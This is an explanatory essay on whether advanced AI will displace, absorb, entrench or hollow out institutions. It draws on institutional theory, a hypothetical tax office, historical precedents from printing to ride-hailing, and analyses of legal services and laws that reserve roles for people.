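# Whether advanced AI would displace or entrench existing institutions

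## What would it mean for AI to displace or entrench an institution?

Writers disagree about what will happen to firms, professions, universities, courts and government offices as advanced artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to do more of the work people do there. Some expect AI to replace many of these institutions within years. Others expect them to adopt AI slowly and stay much as they are, to decay from within, or to become harder to reform. These writers include economists, political scientists, lawyers and AI researchers, and they often use one word for several things. A writer who predicts the end of "the university" may mean that some colleges will close, that employers will stop caring about degrees, or that students will keep enrolling but learn nothing.

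### Rules and players

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economic historian Douglass North. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), North defined institutions as the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another. They include formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as conventions and codes of conduct, and the way people enforce both. North compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. Organisations are groups of people with a common purpose, such as companies, trade unions, city councils and schools.

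The line between rules and players is blurred. Hodgson (2006) pointed out in *What Are Institutions* that every organisation needs rules about who belongs to it, who is in charge and who answers to whom, which makes it a special kind of institution as well as a player. North accepted this in letters to Hodgson, and explained that he treated organisations as single players only to simplify the study of whole economies. The word "institution" is also ambiguous in ordinary speech. *Social Institutions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of "the institution of government", which can mean the current government of Australia, the general type, or all governments taken together.

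An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises what people do, such as the courts, the medical profession, the university or the firm. An organisation is a particular body acting within an institution, for example one court, one hospital or one company.

A company can go bankrupt without weakening the firm as an institution. Its staff leave, its creditors divide what remains, and its name disappears, but company law, the employment contract and the roles of director, shareholder and employee all remain. Bankruptcy is itself one of the institution's rules. On North's account, organisations arise to take up the opportunities that the rules offer, so people will keep founding companies while law and markets reward producing things together under one management. Even if AI start-ups bankrupted half the established companies in an industry, the firm as an institution would survive.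 Displacing it would require another way to coordinate production, without owners, managers and standing employment.

AI might conceivably change institutions themselves, because they exist partly to deal with transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing a deal. North cited an estimate from his work with John Wallis that such transactions absorbed 45 percent of US national product in 1970. Much of that is desk work, which software can make cheaper.

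### Four outcomes and a test for each

Survival is a poor measure of what has happened to an institution. Mahoney and Thelen (2012), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, give the example of the British House of Lords, a chamber of hereditary aristocrats that outlived the arrival of democracy. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it and never did, but the chamber lost much of what its name stood for in 1900. Governments cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958, and sharply reduced the number of hereditary members in 2000.

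Mahoney and Thelen sort institutional changes by what happens to the rules. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, people add new rules to or alongside the old ones. In drift, the rules stay the same but outside conditions change their effect. In conversion, people apply the existing wording differently. Rocco and Thurston complained in *From metaphors to measures* (2013) that the literature lacked clear empirical signs for telling drift, conversion and layering apart.

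Most predictions about AI are about who or what will do a job, so a scheme for classifying them has to track that as well as an institution's rules. It also needs tests that an observer could apply.

| Outcome | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The institution's function passes to something else, and the institution shrinks or ends | If the old institution shut tomorrow, would the job still get done? |
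| Absorption | The institution adopts AI within its existing rules and roles and stays recognisable | Would someone who knew it before AI find the same duties, powers and rights of appeal, still in working order? |
| Entrenchment | AI makes the institution, or those who run it, harder to change or replace | Has AI raised the cost of dismissing the leaders, amending the rules or setting up a rival? |
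| Loss of function | The institution keeps its form but no longer does what it was for | Leaving aside the name, the staff and the paperwork, do people still get what the institution exists to provide? |

Displacement and loss of function are easy to confuse because the old institution stops doing its job in both, but only in displacement does something else take over the job. Entrenchment concerns how hard the next change will be, so it can accompany any of the other outcomes. It doesn't match any of Mahoney and Thelen's types of institutional change, though their theory helps explain it. They argue that the people who benefit from an institution must keep mobilising support to sustain it. AI would entrench those people if it let them sustain the institution with less support.

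### One tax office, four futures

A hypothetical national tax office has 20,000 officials and a director whom the finance minister appoints and can dismiss. Taxpayers file returns each spring, officials assess them, and anyone who disagrees can object and then appeal to a tribunal. The office exists to collect the tax the law sets, from the people who owe it, on grounds they can check and dispute.

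Suppose first that parliament makes banks and employers deduct the right tax from every payment, with an AI system doing the calculation, so that nobody has to file a return. After a few years parliament closes the tax office, and the revenue keeps coming in. This is displacement, even though taxation itself, a much older institution, continues. If the government had instead closed the office and opened a new agency with the same posts for inspectors and the same system of returns and objections, it would only have replaced one organisation with another.

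In the second future, the office keeps its role but gives most of the work to AI. The system reads returns and issues assessments under the existing tax law, officials take the difficult cases, and the tribunal still hears appeals. This is absorption, and a version of it happened before modern AI. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reported that computers decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year in the Netherlands. Fixed rules for spotting possible fraud sent the rest to officials, and citizens could still go to an independent judge. Absorption does not depend on how many staff remain. If the imaginary office shrank from 20,000 officials to 200 but its rules still governed each assessment, the office would have absorbed AI, even though AI had displaced most of an occupation.

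In the third future, the law still allows the minister to dismiss the director. But the director's small team controls the only system that can produce an assessment, the officials who once knew how to do it by hand have retired, and a dispute with the team could stop the state's income within a month. The director is entrenched because no minister dares to use the power of dismissal. The rules could also become entrenched, even under a director who is easy to remove, if the tax code were built into software so tangled that parliament could no longer amend it safely.

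In the fourth case, the tax office sends out assessments on time, but nobody can explain them. A taxpayer who objects gets a reply from the same system, and the tribunal upholds whatever assessment it receives because it has no reasons to examine. Revenue may even rise. The office is performing its function well if that function is to raise money, but not if it is to collect what people lawfully owe on grounds they can dispute. Anyone applying the test therefore has to state the function beforehand, and some of the disagreement about AI and institutions comes from people who have different functions in mind.

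Milder forms of this already exist. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes software that the US tax agency uses to automatically open audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The software selects these returns because they are simple enough for rule-based automation, and the high audit rate falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. The audits are real, but their purpose has arguably shifted from finding missing tax to auditing the returns that are easiest to check.

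### Speed, form and control

How fast an institution changes, what form it ends up with and who holds power in it are separate questions. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, distinguishes whether a change is abrupt or gradual from whether it results in continuity or a break. All four combinations occur. The Soviet Union's political institutions collapsed abruptly and were replaced by others. Many of Germany's economic institutions survived two lost world wars, several changes of regime and foreign occupation in recognisable form.

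German vocational training changed slowly but substantially. An authoritarian government laid its foundation with an 1897 law meant to support independent craftsmen as a counterweight to a revolutionary workers' movement, and unions had no role in it. By the late twentieth century, the system had become central to the partnership between employers and unions, though some core elements of the original remained. The most important revisions had come outside the major political upheavals. The system's form thus partly survived while control passed to a coalition that included the people the system was designed to weaken.

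The tax office could follow any of these paths. If it bought an AI system in January that was deciding nine in ten returns by April, while the law, the posts and the tribunal stayed the same, that would be fast absorption. It would be slowly displaced if one group of taxpayers after another moved to automatic deduction over thirty years, until the office had nothing left to assess. Mahoney and Thelen describe something similar in China and Cuba, where market institutions grew up beside state-controlled ones and could erode them as more people defected. The office with the undismissable director is both absorbed and entrenched. A statistic such as "AI now handles 80 percent of returns" would fit nearly all of these cases, so adoption figures need careful interpretation.

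Control can also move without anyone becoming entrenched. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this in the Dutch student grants office. Officials there once judged each applicant personally. The head of the department might refuse a grant after seeing the student arrive by car, and a young woman could get less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. From the 1960s, computers gradually took over these decisions. Officials could no longer decide on a whim, and much of their power passed to the software designers and system analysts who turned the law into code and never met an applicant. Bovens and Zouridis thought the automated system applied the law almost perfectly in ordinary cases, but they worried about due process in difficult ones and about who would check the designers.

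### What kind of AI

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, regardless of how the system works or scores on tests. Such AI would change some institutions more or less by definition, so the dispute is over which ones, how and when. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is defined by ability. Bullock and colleagues use the term for systems that match or exceed people at all decision-making tasks, and for practical purposes set the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work.

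An AI system's ability does not by itself change what an institution does. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation in which a model identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist. But the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A chatbot can tell a taxpayer which expenses are deductible, but an agent with access to the taxpayer's accounts could also gather the receipts, fill in and file the return, notice if the tax office rejected an item, and draft an objection. A role in an institution consists of such tasks, so a capable enough agent could fill it. Bullock and colleagues call agents that fill government roles "artificial bureaucrats".

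As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved math problems that had been open for decades. More than a billion people use AI in some form. Developers still lack reliable ways to make these systems pursue the intended goals or to monitor what they do.

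### The main positions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that institutions will adopt over decades. Samuel Hammond expects AI to advance faster than many existing institutions can adapt, and to replace them quickly. *How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey, argues that the way AI systems are built erodes the expertise, decision-making and human contact on which universities, the press and the rule of law depend. Writers concerned with concentrated power fear that AI will let rulers and managers keep their positions without the cooperation of the people they now rely on. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, which Hammond wrote with Bullock and others, argues that AI could push free societies towards a state that is too powerful or one that is too weak to govern.

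## What did earlier technologies do to the institutions they met?

Writers who expect AI to upend institutions often cite the printing press, and those who expect slow change often cite electricity. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) assumes that AI will be at least as destabilising as printing was. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the decades that factories took to make good use of electric motors. Both precedents are more complicated than these comparisons suggest, since the Church was a major customer of printers for two generations before the Reformation, and the owners of steam-driven factories had sound financial reasons to delay switching to electricity.

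### Printing and the Church

Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first movable-type press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books. Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, describes how the Catholic Church used presses for ordinances, papal decrees, indulgences and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Numerous monasteries also took in printers, and to an observer in 1510 the Church would have seemed to have absorbed the new technology.

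Martin Luther published his complaints against the Church in 1517, and by 1520 his writings had sold more than 300,000 copies. It is hard to establish how much the press contributed to the spread of Protestantism, because large, literate, self-governing cities were more likely to attract a printer and may also have been more open to Luther for reasons unrelated to printing. To address this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz. Printers had spread from there in rough circles, so a nearby city was more likely to have a press whatever its religious leanings. Using only the differences in press adoption that distance predicts, Rubin estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The estimate fell to 44 points for 1560 and 29 for 1600. The version Rubin published in 2014 gives 29 points as the minimum for 1600.

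The method works only if distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. That is debatable, because Luther's city, Wittenberg, was about 250 miles from Mainz and his ideas also travelled by word of mouth. There were also exceptions, such as Cologne, which rejected the Reformation despite being one of the earliest centres of printing in the Holy Roman Empire. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, caution against assuming that other countries followed the German pattern, in which evangelicals dominated the presses during Luther's early years.

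Even in Germany, the Reformation depended on preachers and city councils as well as pamphlets. Most of the reformers who converted cities already held posts in the Church and could preach to its congregations. City councils appointed sympathetic preachers, and some councillors hoped to confiscate Church property. In the cities that converted for good, a reformed church displaced the Roman one and took over its work. But people still went to church on Sunday, often in the same building, so the older institution of Christian worship survived.

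Hammond also credits printing with driving the consolidation of the modern nation-state. Benedict Anderson made the best-known argument for a link in *Imagined Communities* (1983). He argued that publishers looking for readers beyond the small Latin market helped to standardise national languages, and that people who read the same language came to think of themselves as one nation. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran find that the Reformation did much to promote the vernacular in printing and education in the Holy Roman Empire, which supports one step of this argument. The rest is harder to show, since Germany, where European printing began, had no nation-state until 1871.

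Printing also helped commercial institutions grow. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities, though they had not been growing faster before. Ports gained most. Dittmar attributes these gains to the arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals that printers sold, which taught people to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep double-entry accounts. The benefits stayed local because books were expensive to move. Freight and insurance for 21 books sent from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Yet economists have found no sign of the press in aggregate productivity figures, so a technology can reorganise religion and trade without a visible effect on those figures.

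### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that most sectors use and that prompts further inventions in them. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared electricity with the computer to explain why rapid innovation in computing had brought disappointing productivity gains. He argued that the early decades of electric power had followed much the same pattern.

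In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a metal shaft that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the whole network turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room of machines.

American manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883. Initially they replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. Electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

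Factories then moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute these gains to the changes in factory design that unit drive allowed. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and could alter one department without stopping the rest. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by more than 5 percent a year, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for roughly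 three decades. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to buildings and machines that still worked. An owner with a sound steam-age plant would have had to write most of it off to get the full benefit of electricity. Power was also expensive until regional utilities grew large enough to supply it cheaply, which happened only after political changes freed them from regulation by town governments. Expensive labour also contributed to the surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to reorganise work even without electricity. It is therefore difficult to say how much of the surge electricity would have produced alone.

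The factory as an institution absorbed electric power. Most factories gave up their steam engines and overhead shafts, but they still had owners, managers and hired workers. The productivity figures cover whole industries, so they do not show how many established companies rebuilt their plants and how many lost out to newcomers.

### Computers in government

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), criticised the computer's role in preserving American institutions. He argued that problems of growth and complexity after the Second World War might have forced these institutions to change radically, but the computer arrived just in time "to entrench and stabilize" them (quoted in Stalder, *Computers as conservative technologies*, 1999). *Computer power conserves power* (2021) recounts his example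 of air defence. A memorandum to the US Navy had warned that people could not pass information to one another fast enough for modern air warfare. The armed forces could have handed more decisions to smaller local units, but computers let them keep planning and command at the centre.

Another example comes from Weizenbaum, who helped design an early computer system for Bank of America. He told Diana ben-Aaron, in *Weizenbaum Examines Computers and Society* (1985), that without computers, banks facing a flood of cheques might have had to decentralise or split into regions. They might instead have hired more clerks, and because banks did adopt computers, it is very hard to test what would have happened without them.

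A research group at the University of California, Irvine, studied whether computers changed who had influence inside city governments. In *The interests served by technological reform*, Kraemer and Dutton (1979) used 1976 data on 42 American cities that had more than 50,000 residents and already used computers. They compared five hypotheses: that computing would benefit professional managers, technically trained planners, elected politicians, all three groups together, or whoever already ran the city. The researchers surveyed officials and carried out case studies, then judged whether computing had raised or lowered each kind of official's influence.

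Kraemer and Dutton found that computing had raised some official's influence in 54 percent of the cities they studied and lowered some official's in 27 percent. Planners and top managers each gained in about 27 percent of cities and mayors in 19 percent. City councils were the only group to lose more often than they gained. Who gained depended on how the city was already governed. Where voters elected a powerful mayor, influence tended to shift to the mayor, and where the council employed a professional city manager, to the manager. In large cities with independent-minded departments, the departments and planners did best. Kraemer and Dutton called this pattern "reinforcement politics". *Computers and Politics* (1982), by Danziger, Dutton, Kling and Kraemer, came out of the same project and reached a similar conclusion.

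The effects were subtle, though. Each type of official made general use of the city's data on its population and economy in only about a tenth of the cities. The researchers also observed each city at only one point in time, so they had to infer how influence had changed from interviews and their own judgement. Greater influence is also not the same as entrenchment, since a mayor who can monitor the departments more closely might still lose the next election. The study is good evidence of absorption but at most weak evidence of entrenchment.

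Two later papers by the Irvine researchers examined whether newer technology had different effects. *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (Kraemer and King, 2003) reviewed decades of studies and rejected the idea that computers bring about reform in government. In the 1970s, for example, American governments spent heavily on systems for sharing client information among local welfare agencies, hoping this would help integrate their services. The agencies saw no benefit to themselves, and both the systems and the reform failed. In other cases, too, the effects depended on who controlled the technology. Middle managers in charge of computing tended to use it to increase their own numbers, while top managers tended to use it to reduce the number of middle managers, especially when money was short.

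Kraemer and King's explanation is that those who decide how an organisation will use computers usually already run it and rarely want to lose power. Their review is limited because it presents no new data and much of its evidence comes from their own group. It also covers the internet years thinly because, they complain, scholars had almost stopped doing systematic research on the effects of government computing after the 1980s. One exception was a study of US federal agencies by the political scientist Jane Fountain, who had expected the internet to overwhelm old organisational forms but found that it mostly made superficial changes.

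The Dutch student grants office that Bovens and Zouridis studied looks like a counterexample because power there did pass to software designers, but its computers did a different job from those in the American cities. The Dutch system came to decide the grants itself, whereas the American computers mostly gave information to officials, who still made the decisions.

### Schools, universities and hospitals

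People have predicted for a century that technology would transform schools. Thomas Edison expected film to replace most textbooks within a few years. In *Teachers and Machines* (1986), the education historian Larry Cuban studied the use of film, radio, television and early computers in American classrooms, and found that most teachers used each of them only occasionally. Equipment was scarce or awkward, but Cuban thought the demands of the job mattered more. A teacher with thirty pupils, a fixed timetable and a syllabus to cover uses whatever helps with those, and a textbook and a blackboard help a great deal. In *Oversold and Underused* (2001), Cuban found that most teachers in Silicon Valley schools with plenty of computers still taught much as before.

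Universities seemed more exposed around 2012, when several companies and non-profits began to offer free online courses to anyone with an internet connection. Some enthusiasts thought that few conventional universities would survive. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined records of 5.6 million learners on Harvard and MIT courses between 2012 and 2018. Most learners never returned after their first year. In 2017–18 only about 3 percent of participants finished a course, compared with 46 percent of those who had paid for a certificate. Course providers turned to helping universities run online degrees, mainly for professionals.

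The same machine can lead to different arrangements even within a single profession. Stephen Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986) followed the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals that had bought identical CT scanners. In both, the technologists who ran the scanners gained some authority from the radiologists, the doctors above them, but they gained far more at one hospital than at the other. Barley traced the difference to who understood the scanner when it arrived and to habits that formed in the first months of working together. A study of two hospitals cannot establish how common such shifts are, but it does show that new technology does not inevitably reinforce the existing hierarchy.

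### Two displacements by the internet

American newspapers earned almost $20 billion from classified advertising in 2000 and less than $5 billion in 2012. People still sold cars and looked for flats, but they had moved to websites such as Craigslist, which charged nothing for most advertisements and could reach more readers. This was displacement, because most of those sales would still have gone ahead if newspapers had closed their classified pages altogether in 2012. The shift also damaged local reporting, which classified advertising had helped to pay for, since Craigslist did not employ reporters.

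Hammond gives the example of taxis. Before ride-hailing apps, passengers relied on a city's taxi regulations for assurance that a driver was probably safe and would charge a standard fare. The apps offered driver ratings, tracking and a price agreed in advance. By Hammond's rough figures, taxis' share of such trips in New York City fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. Hammond describes this as a small-scale regime change, in which private platforms took over from a public commission, but that overstates what happened in New York. Uber entered the city under the looser licences that already existed for other hired cars, so the limit on the number of taxis did not apply to it. The same commission kept licensing the drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of app-based cars too. The old taxi permits lost most of their value, but the commission survived and adapted.

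### What separated displacement from absorption

Three factors recur in these cases: who controlled licences and money, whether outsiders could reach the public, and whether the institutions' old assets kept their value.

| Case | Outcome | Who controlled licences and money | Could outsiders reach the public? | Did old assets keep their value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and the Church, in cities that became Protestant | Displacement | Councils and princes, who could change sides | Yes, through pamphlets and preachers | Yes, but councils could seize them |
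| Electric motors and factories | Absorption | Factory owners | Yes, by building new plants | Yes, for several decades |
| Computers and city government | Absorption | The officials already in charge | No | Yes |
| Online courses and universities | Absorption | Universities, which award the degrees | Yes, but without degrees to offer | Yes, especially reputation |
| Websites and classified advertising | Displacement | Advertisers, with no licence required | Yes | No |
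| Ride-hailing and New York taxis | Displacement of most taxi trips | The city, which already had a looser licence | Yes | No |

Access to the public was not enough to displace an institution. Online courses reached millions of people but did not displace universities, because most students also wanted a degree that employers would recognise. Control over licences and money better distinguishes the institutions that were displaced from those that survived. Displacement happened where the people who could authorise or pay for an alternative had reasons to do so, as with councils that wanted Church property or advertisers who wanted a lower price. A licence can be weak protection, as the taxi case shows, because it keeps out only the competitors it covers.

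Kraemer and King make a similar distinction between business and government. Companies such as Dell, Amazon and eBay used computing to build new kinds of business, and competition forced others to respond. A newcomer cannot set up a competing city government. Political leaders can reorganise government, but Kraemer and King argue that it cannot be destroyed and replaced as businesses are without serious harm to the people who depend on it.

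Six cases are too few to prove a rule, especially when they are famous and their outcomes are already known. The conditions also overlap. For instance, taxi permits lost their value because outsiders could reach passengers. The conditions are best used as questions to ask about the next case.

### A technology that can do expert work

This history may be a limited guide to advanced AI because a press or an electric motor could not run a factory or teach a class. People had to work out how to use the machines, and that took time. Devine describes how manufacturers first saw electricity as a way to bring power to the factory, and only later as a way to distribute power inside it. An AI system that could redesign the work as well as do it might shorten that stage considerably. Many offices can also use AI on computers they already own, without pulling down a building, but they have their own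 equivalents of the overhead shaft, such as old databases, long contracts and procedures written into law.

The closest precedent for machines doing managerial work is a 1958 forecast by Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler that information technology would eliminate most middle managers by the 1980s, leaving organisations shaped like an hourglass. Kraemer and King note that firms did become leaner, but the hourglass never appeared. This is weak evidence about AI, because the computers of the time could show a manager that a project was over budget but could not call the supplier, renegotiate the contract and reassign the staff, as an AI agent might.

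The politics of adoption should carry over better. Somebody still has to decide which system to buy and which posts to abolish, and the findings on middle managers suggest that these choices depend heavily on who makes them. Reinforcement may not carry over as well. City leaders in the 1970s stayed in control partly because computers only informed their decisions. Once a system makes the decisions, as in the Dutch grants office, power can pass to the people who design it. Power could also pass to leaders, if they no longer need so many subordinates to cooperate.

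AI with expert ability would remove some of the obstacles that earlier technologies faced, but not all of them. Free online courses offered recorded lectures but little individual help, which may be one reason so few people finished them. A good AI tutor could provide that help at any hour. It still could not award a degree, so a student who learned only from it would have to persuade employers to accept some other proof of learning. If enough employers did, universities would start to look more like newspapers in 2000. Otherwise, universities would probably end up buying AI tutors, as they did online courses.

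## Why might institutions absorb AI slowly?

The best-known argument for slow absorption comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They predict that AI's effects on the economy and society will take decades to unfold. They call AI "normal" to reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to matter a great deal.

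### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into three stages. First, researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn the methods into products, which Narayanan and Kapoor call innovation. In the last stage, diffusion, use of the products spreads, and firms may have to reorganise and governments may have to change laws. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which share the essay's title, split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation.

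| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Poor reliability and the last steps to a usable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
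| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and social norms |

The slowest stage between invention and use sets the pace, so a model can improve sharply in a month while the hospitals that might use it stay the same for years. Narayanan and Kapoor say this would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

Products lag behind methods partly because tests of a model can fail to measure what a job requires. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. Developers also cannot let a product learn freely where mistakes could cause serious harm. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software allowed more realistic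 driving and so produced better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each new version could do.

AI spreads most slowly where errors can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because nobody can foresee all the ways in which a complex model might fail. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

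Another possible explanation for the lag is that complex models predict people's lives only slightly better than simple ones, so the agencies had little reason to switch. If so, they might adopt a clearly superior tool much faster.

In less dangerous fields, habits and coordination problems are the main limits on adoption, as they were when factories reorganised around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks have become obvious. They also restate their thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so individuals, organisations and governments have many opportunities to shape what happens after a model appears.

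This argument is mainly about speed. Narayanan expects most tasks to become a matter of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, and compares the change to the industrial revolution. A profession could therefore look very different by 2060 even if institutions absorb AI slowly. The argument also does not cover misuse. A follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

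### A lawsuit that takes 100 days

Suppose a lawsuit takes 100 days. The lawyers spend 30 of them on research and drafting, and the other 70 waiting for the other side, the client and the court. If AI makes research and drafting ten times faster, those 30 days shrink to 3 and the lawsuit takes 73. Even if AI did this work instantly, the lawsuit would still take 70 days, which is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

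Under Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time. For example, if AI makes 30% of a process ten times faster, the whole process still takes 0.7 + 0.3/10, or 73%, of its original time. A large gain on one task can therefore make little difference to a whole institution. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the steps that AI now tackles, so the remaining delays tend to lie elsewhere.

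The calculation assumes that the other 70 days stay as they are, but they might change. If both parties agreed to let an AI arbitrator decide the case within 10 days of receiving the documents, the whole dispute would take 13 days. Halving the original 100 days would take a smaller reform, since the parties and the court would only have to remove 23 of the 70 days.

The 70 days not spent drafting could also grow. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a year and can decide 1,000. If cheap drafting doubles the number of lawsuits and nobody appoints more judges, the court will have 1,000 extra cases waiting after one year, and a new plaintiff would wait about a year longer than before. Drafting could also go from 3 days back to 30 if each side used its new speed to write ten times as much. The lawsuit would then take 100 days again, even if the other 70 days stayed the same.

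### Legal services

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) identifies obstacles in American law that closely match these possibilities. It argues that advanced AI will not, by default, help people get the legal results they want at lower cost. AI may make motions and contracts much cheaper to produce, but clients want to resolve a dispute or protect a right, and the price of that can stay high.

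American states prohibit people without a licence from doing legal work, and in some places this is a felony. Debt collection shows the harm these rules can do. Collectors filed about 4 million lawsuits in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993, and more than 70 percent of defendants lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit. New York offers a tick-box reply form, but one of the defences it lists is "laches", which means that the plaintiff delayed unreasonably. A non-profit called Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and sought a court ruling that this was lawful. A federal judge protected the volunteers in 2022, but an appeals court threw out that protection in September 2025.

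A chatbot could explain legal forms to every defendant in New York for very little money, but it is unclear whether its developer would be practising law illegally. LegalZoom, which prepares routine legal documents online, has faced lawsuits over this question for more than a decade, in states including Missouri, North Carolina and New Jersey. It compensated customers in the Missouri case and changed its business model.

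Most states also restrict who can own a law firm or share its fees, which makes it hard for outside investors to build large, efficient legal businesses. A 2017 survey by the software company Clio found that lawyers spent 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work and collected payment for 1.6 hours. They spent much of the rest finding clients and doing administrative work. Curl and colleagues accept that AI could cut the cost of these tasks without doing any legal work.

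A lawyer's value in a lawsuit depends on how good the other side's lawyer is. If AI makes both lawyers more productive, each may have to do more work to get the same result. Curl and colleagues compare this to the digitisation of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Search software made documents easier to review, but there were also far more of them, and lawyers could demand too many or bury their opponents in irrelevant ones. Large American companies reported that their average yearly spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

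These figures do not show that digitisation raised costs, since companies may also have fought more or bigger cases. The evidence on discovery is limited, as Curl and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that better tools were not enough to make litigation cheap.

Contract negotiations are less adversarial because both sides usually want the deal. Even so, the typical American merger agreement grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, argues that the extra pages were a valuable response to new legal risks. If he is right, some of the extra work that AI makes possible will also be worthwhile.

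**Human involvement.** Judges need time to decide cases, and clients need time to understand what they are signing. Yonathan Arbel, a legal scholar, makes a rough prediction that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Expanding the courts to match would be expensive. Arbel calculates that moving all $2.7 billion of America's civil legal aid funding to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent.

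In debt collection, some overwhelmed state courts have passed cases to assistants or run "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence. A court that approves claims without examining them no longer performs its function, even if its form is unchanged. However, an early report from Brazil suggests that AI is helping judges there close cases faster. Curl and colleagues oppose replacing judges with AI altogether, but they acknowledge that the need for human involvement is a value judgement. A society that did not share that judgement could remove the bottleneck of human involvement.

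### Laws that reserve a role for people

Legal requirements for human involvement extend far beyond the courts. Around a fifth of American jobs require formal certification, according to Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, which sorts such requirements by the part they reserve for a person:

- **Acting.** Only licence holders may do certain work. A federal court upheld a North Carolina rule that treated a drone operator's maps and models as unlicensed surveying.
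- **Being present.** American freight trains must have two crew members on board.
- **Deciding.** An AI system may summarise the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
- **Controlling the machine.** Airliners need a pilot and a co-pilot even when automated systems do most of the flying.
- **Taking responsibility.** Company officers must certify official filings.

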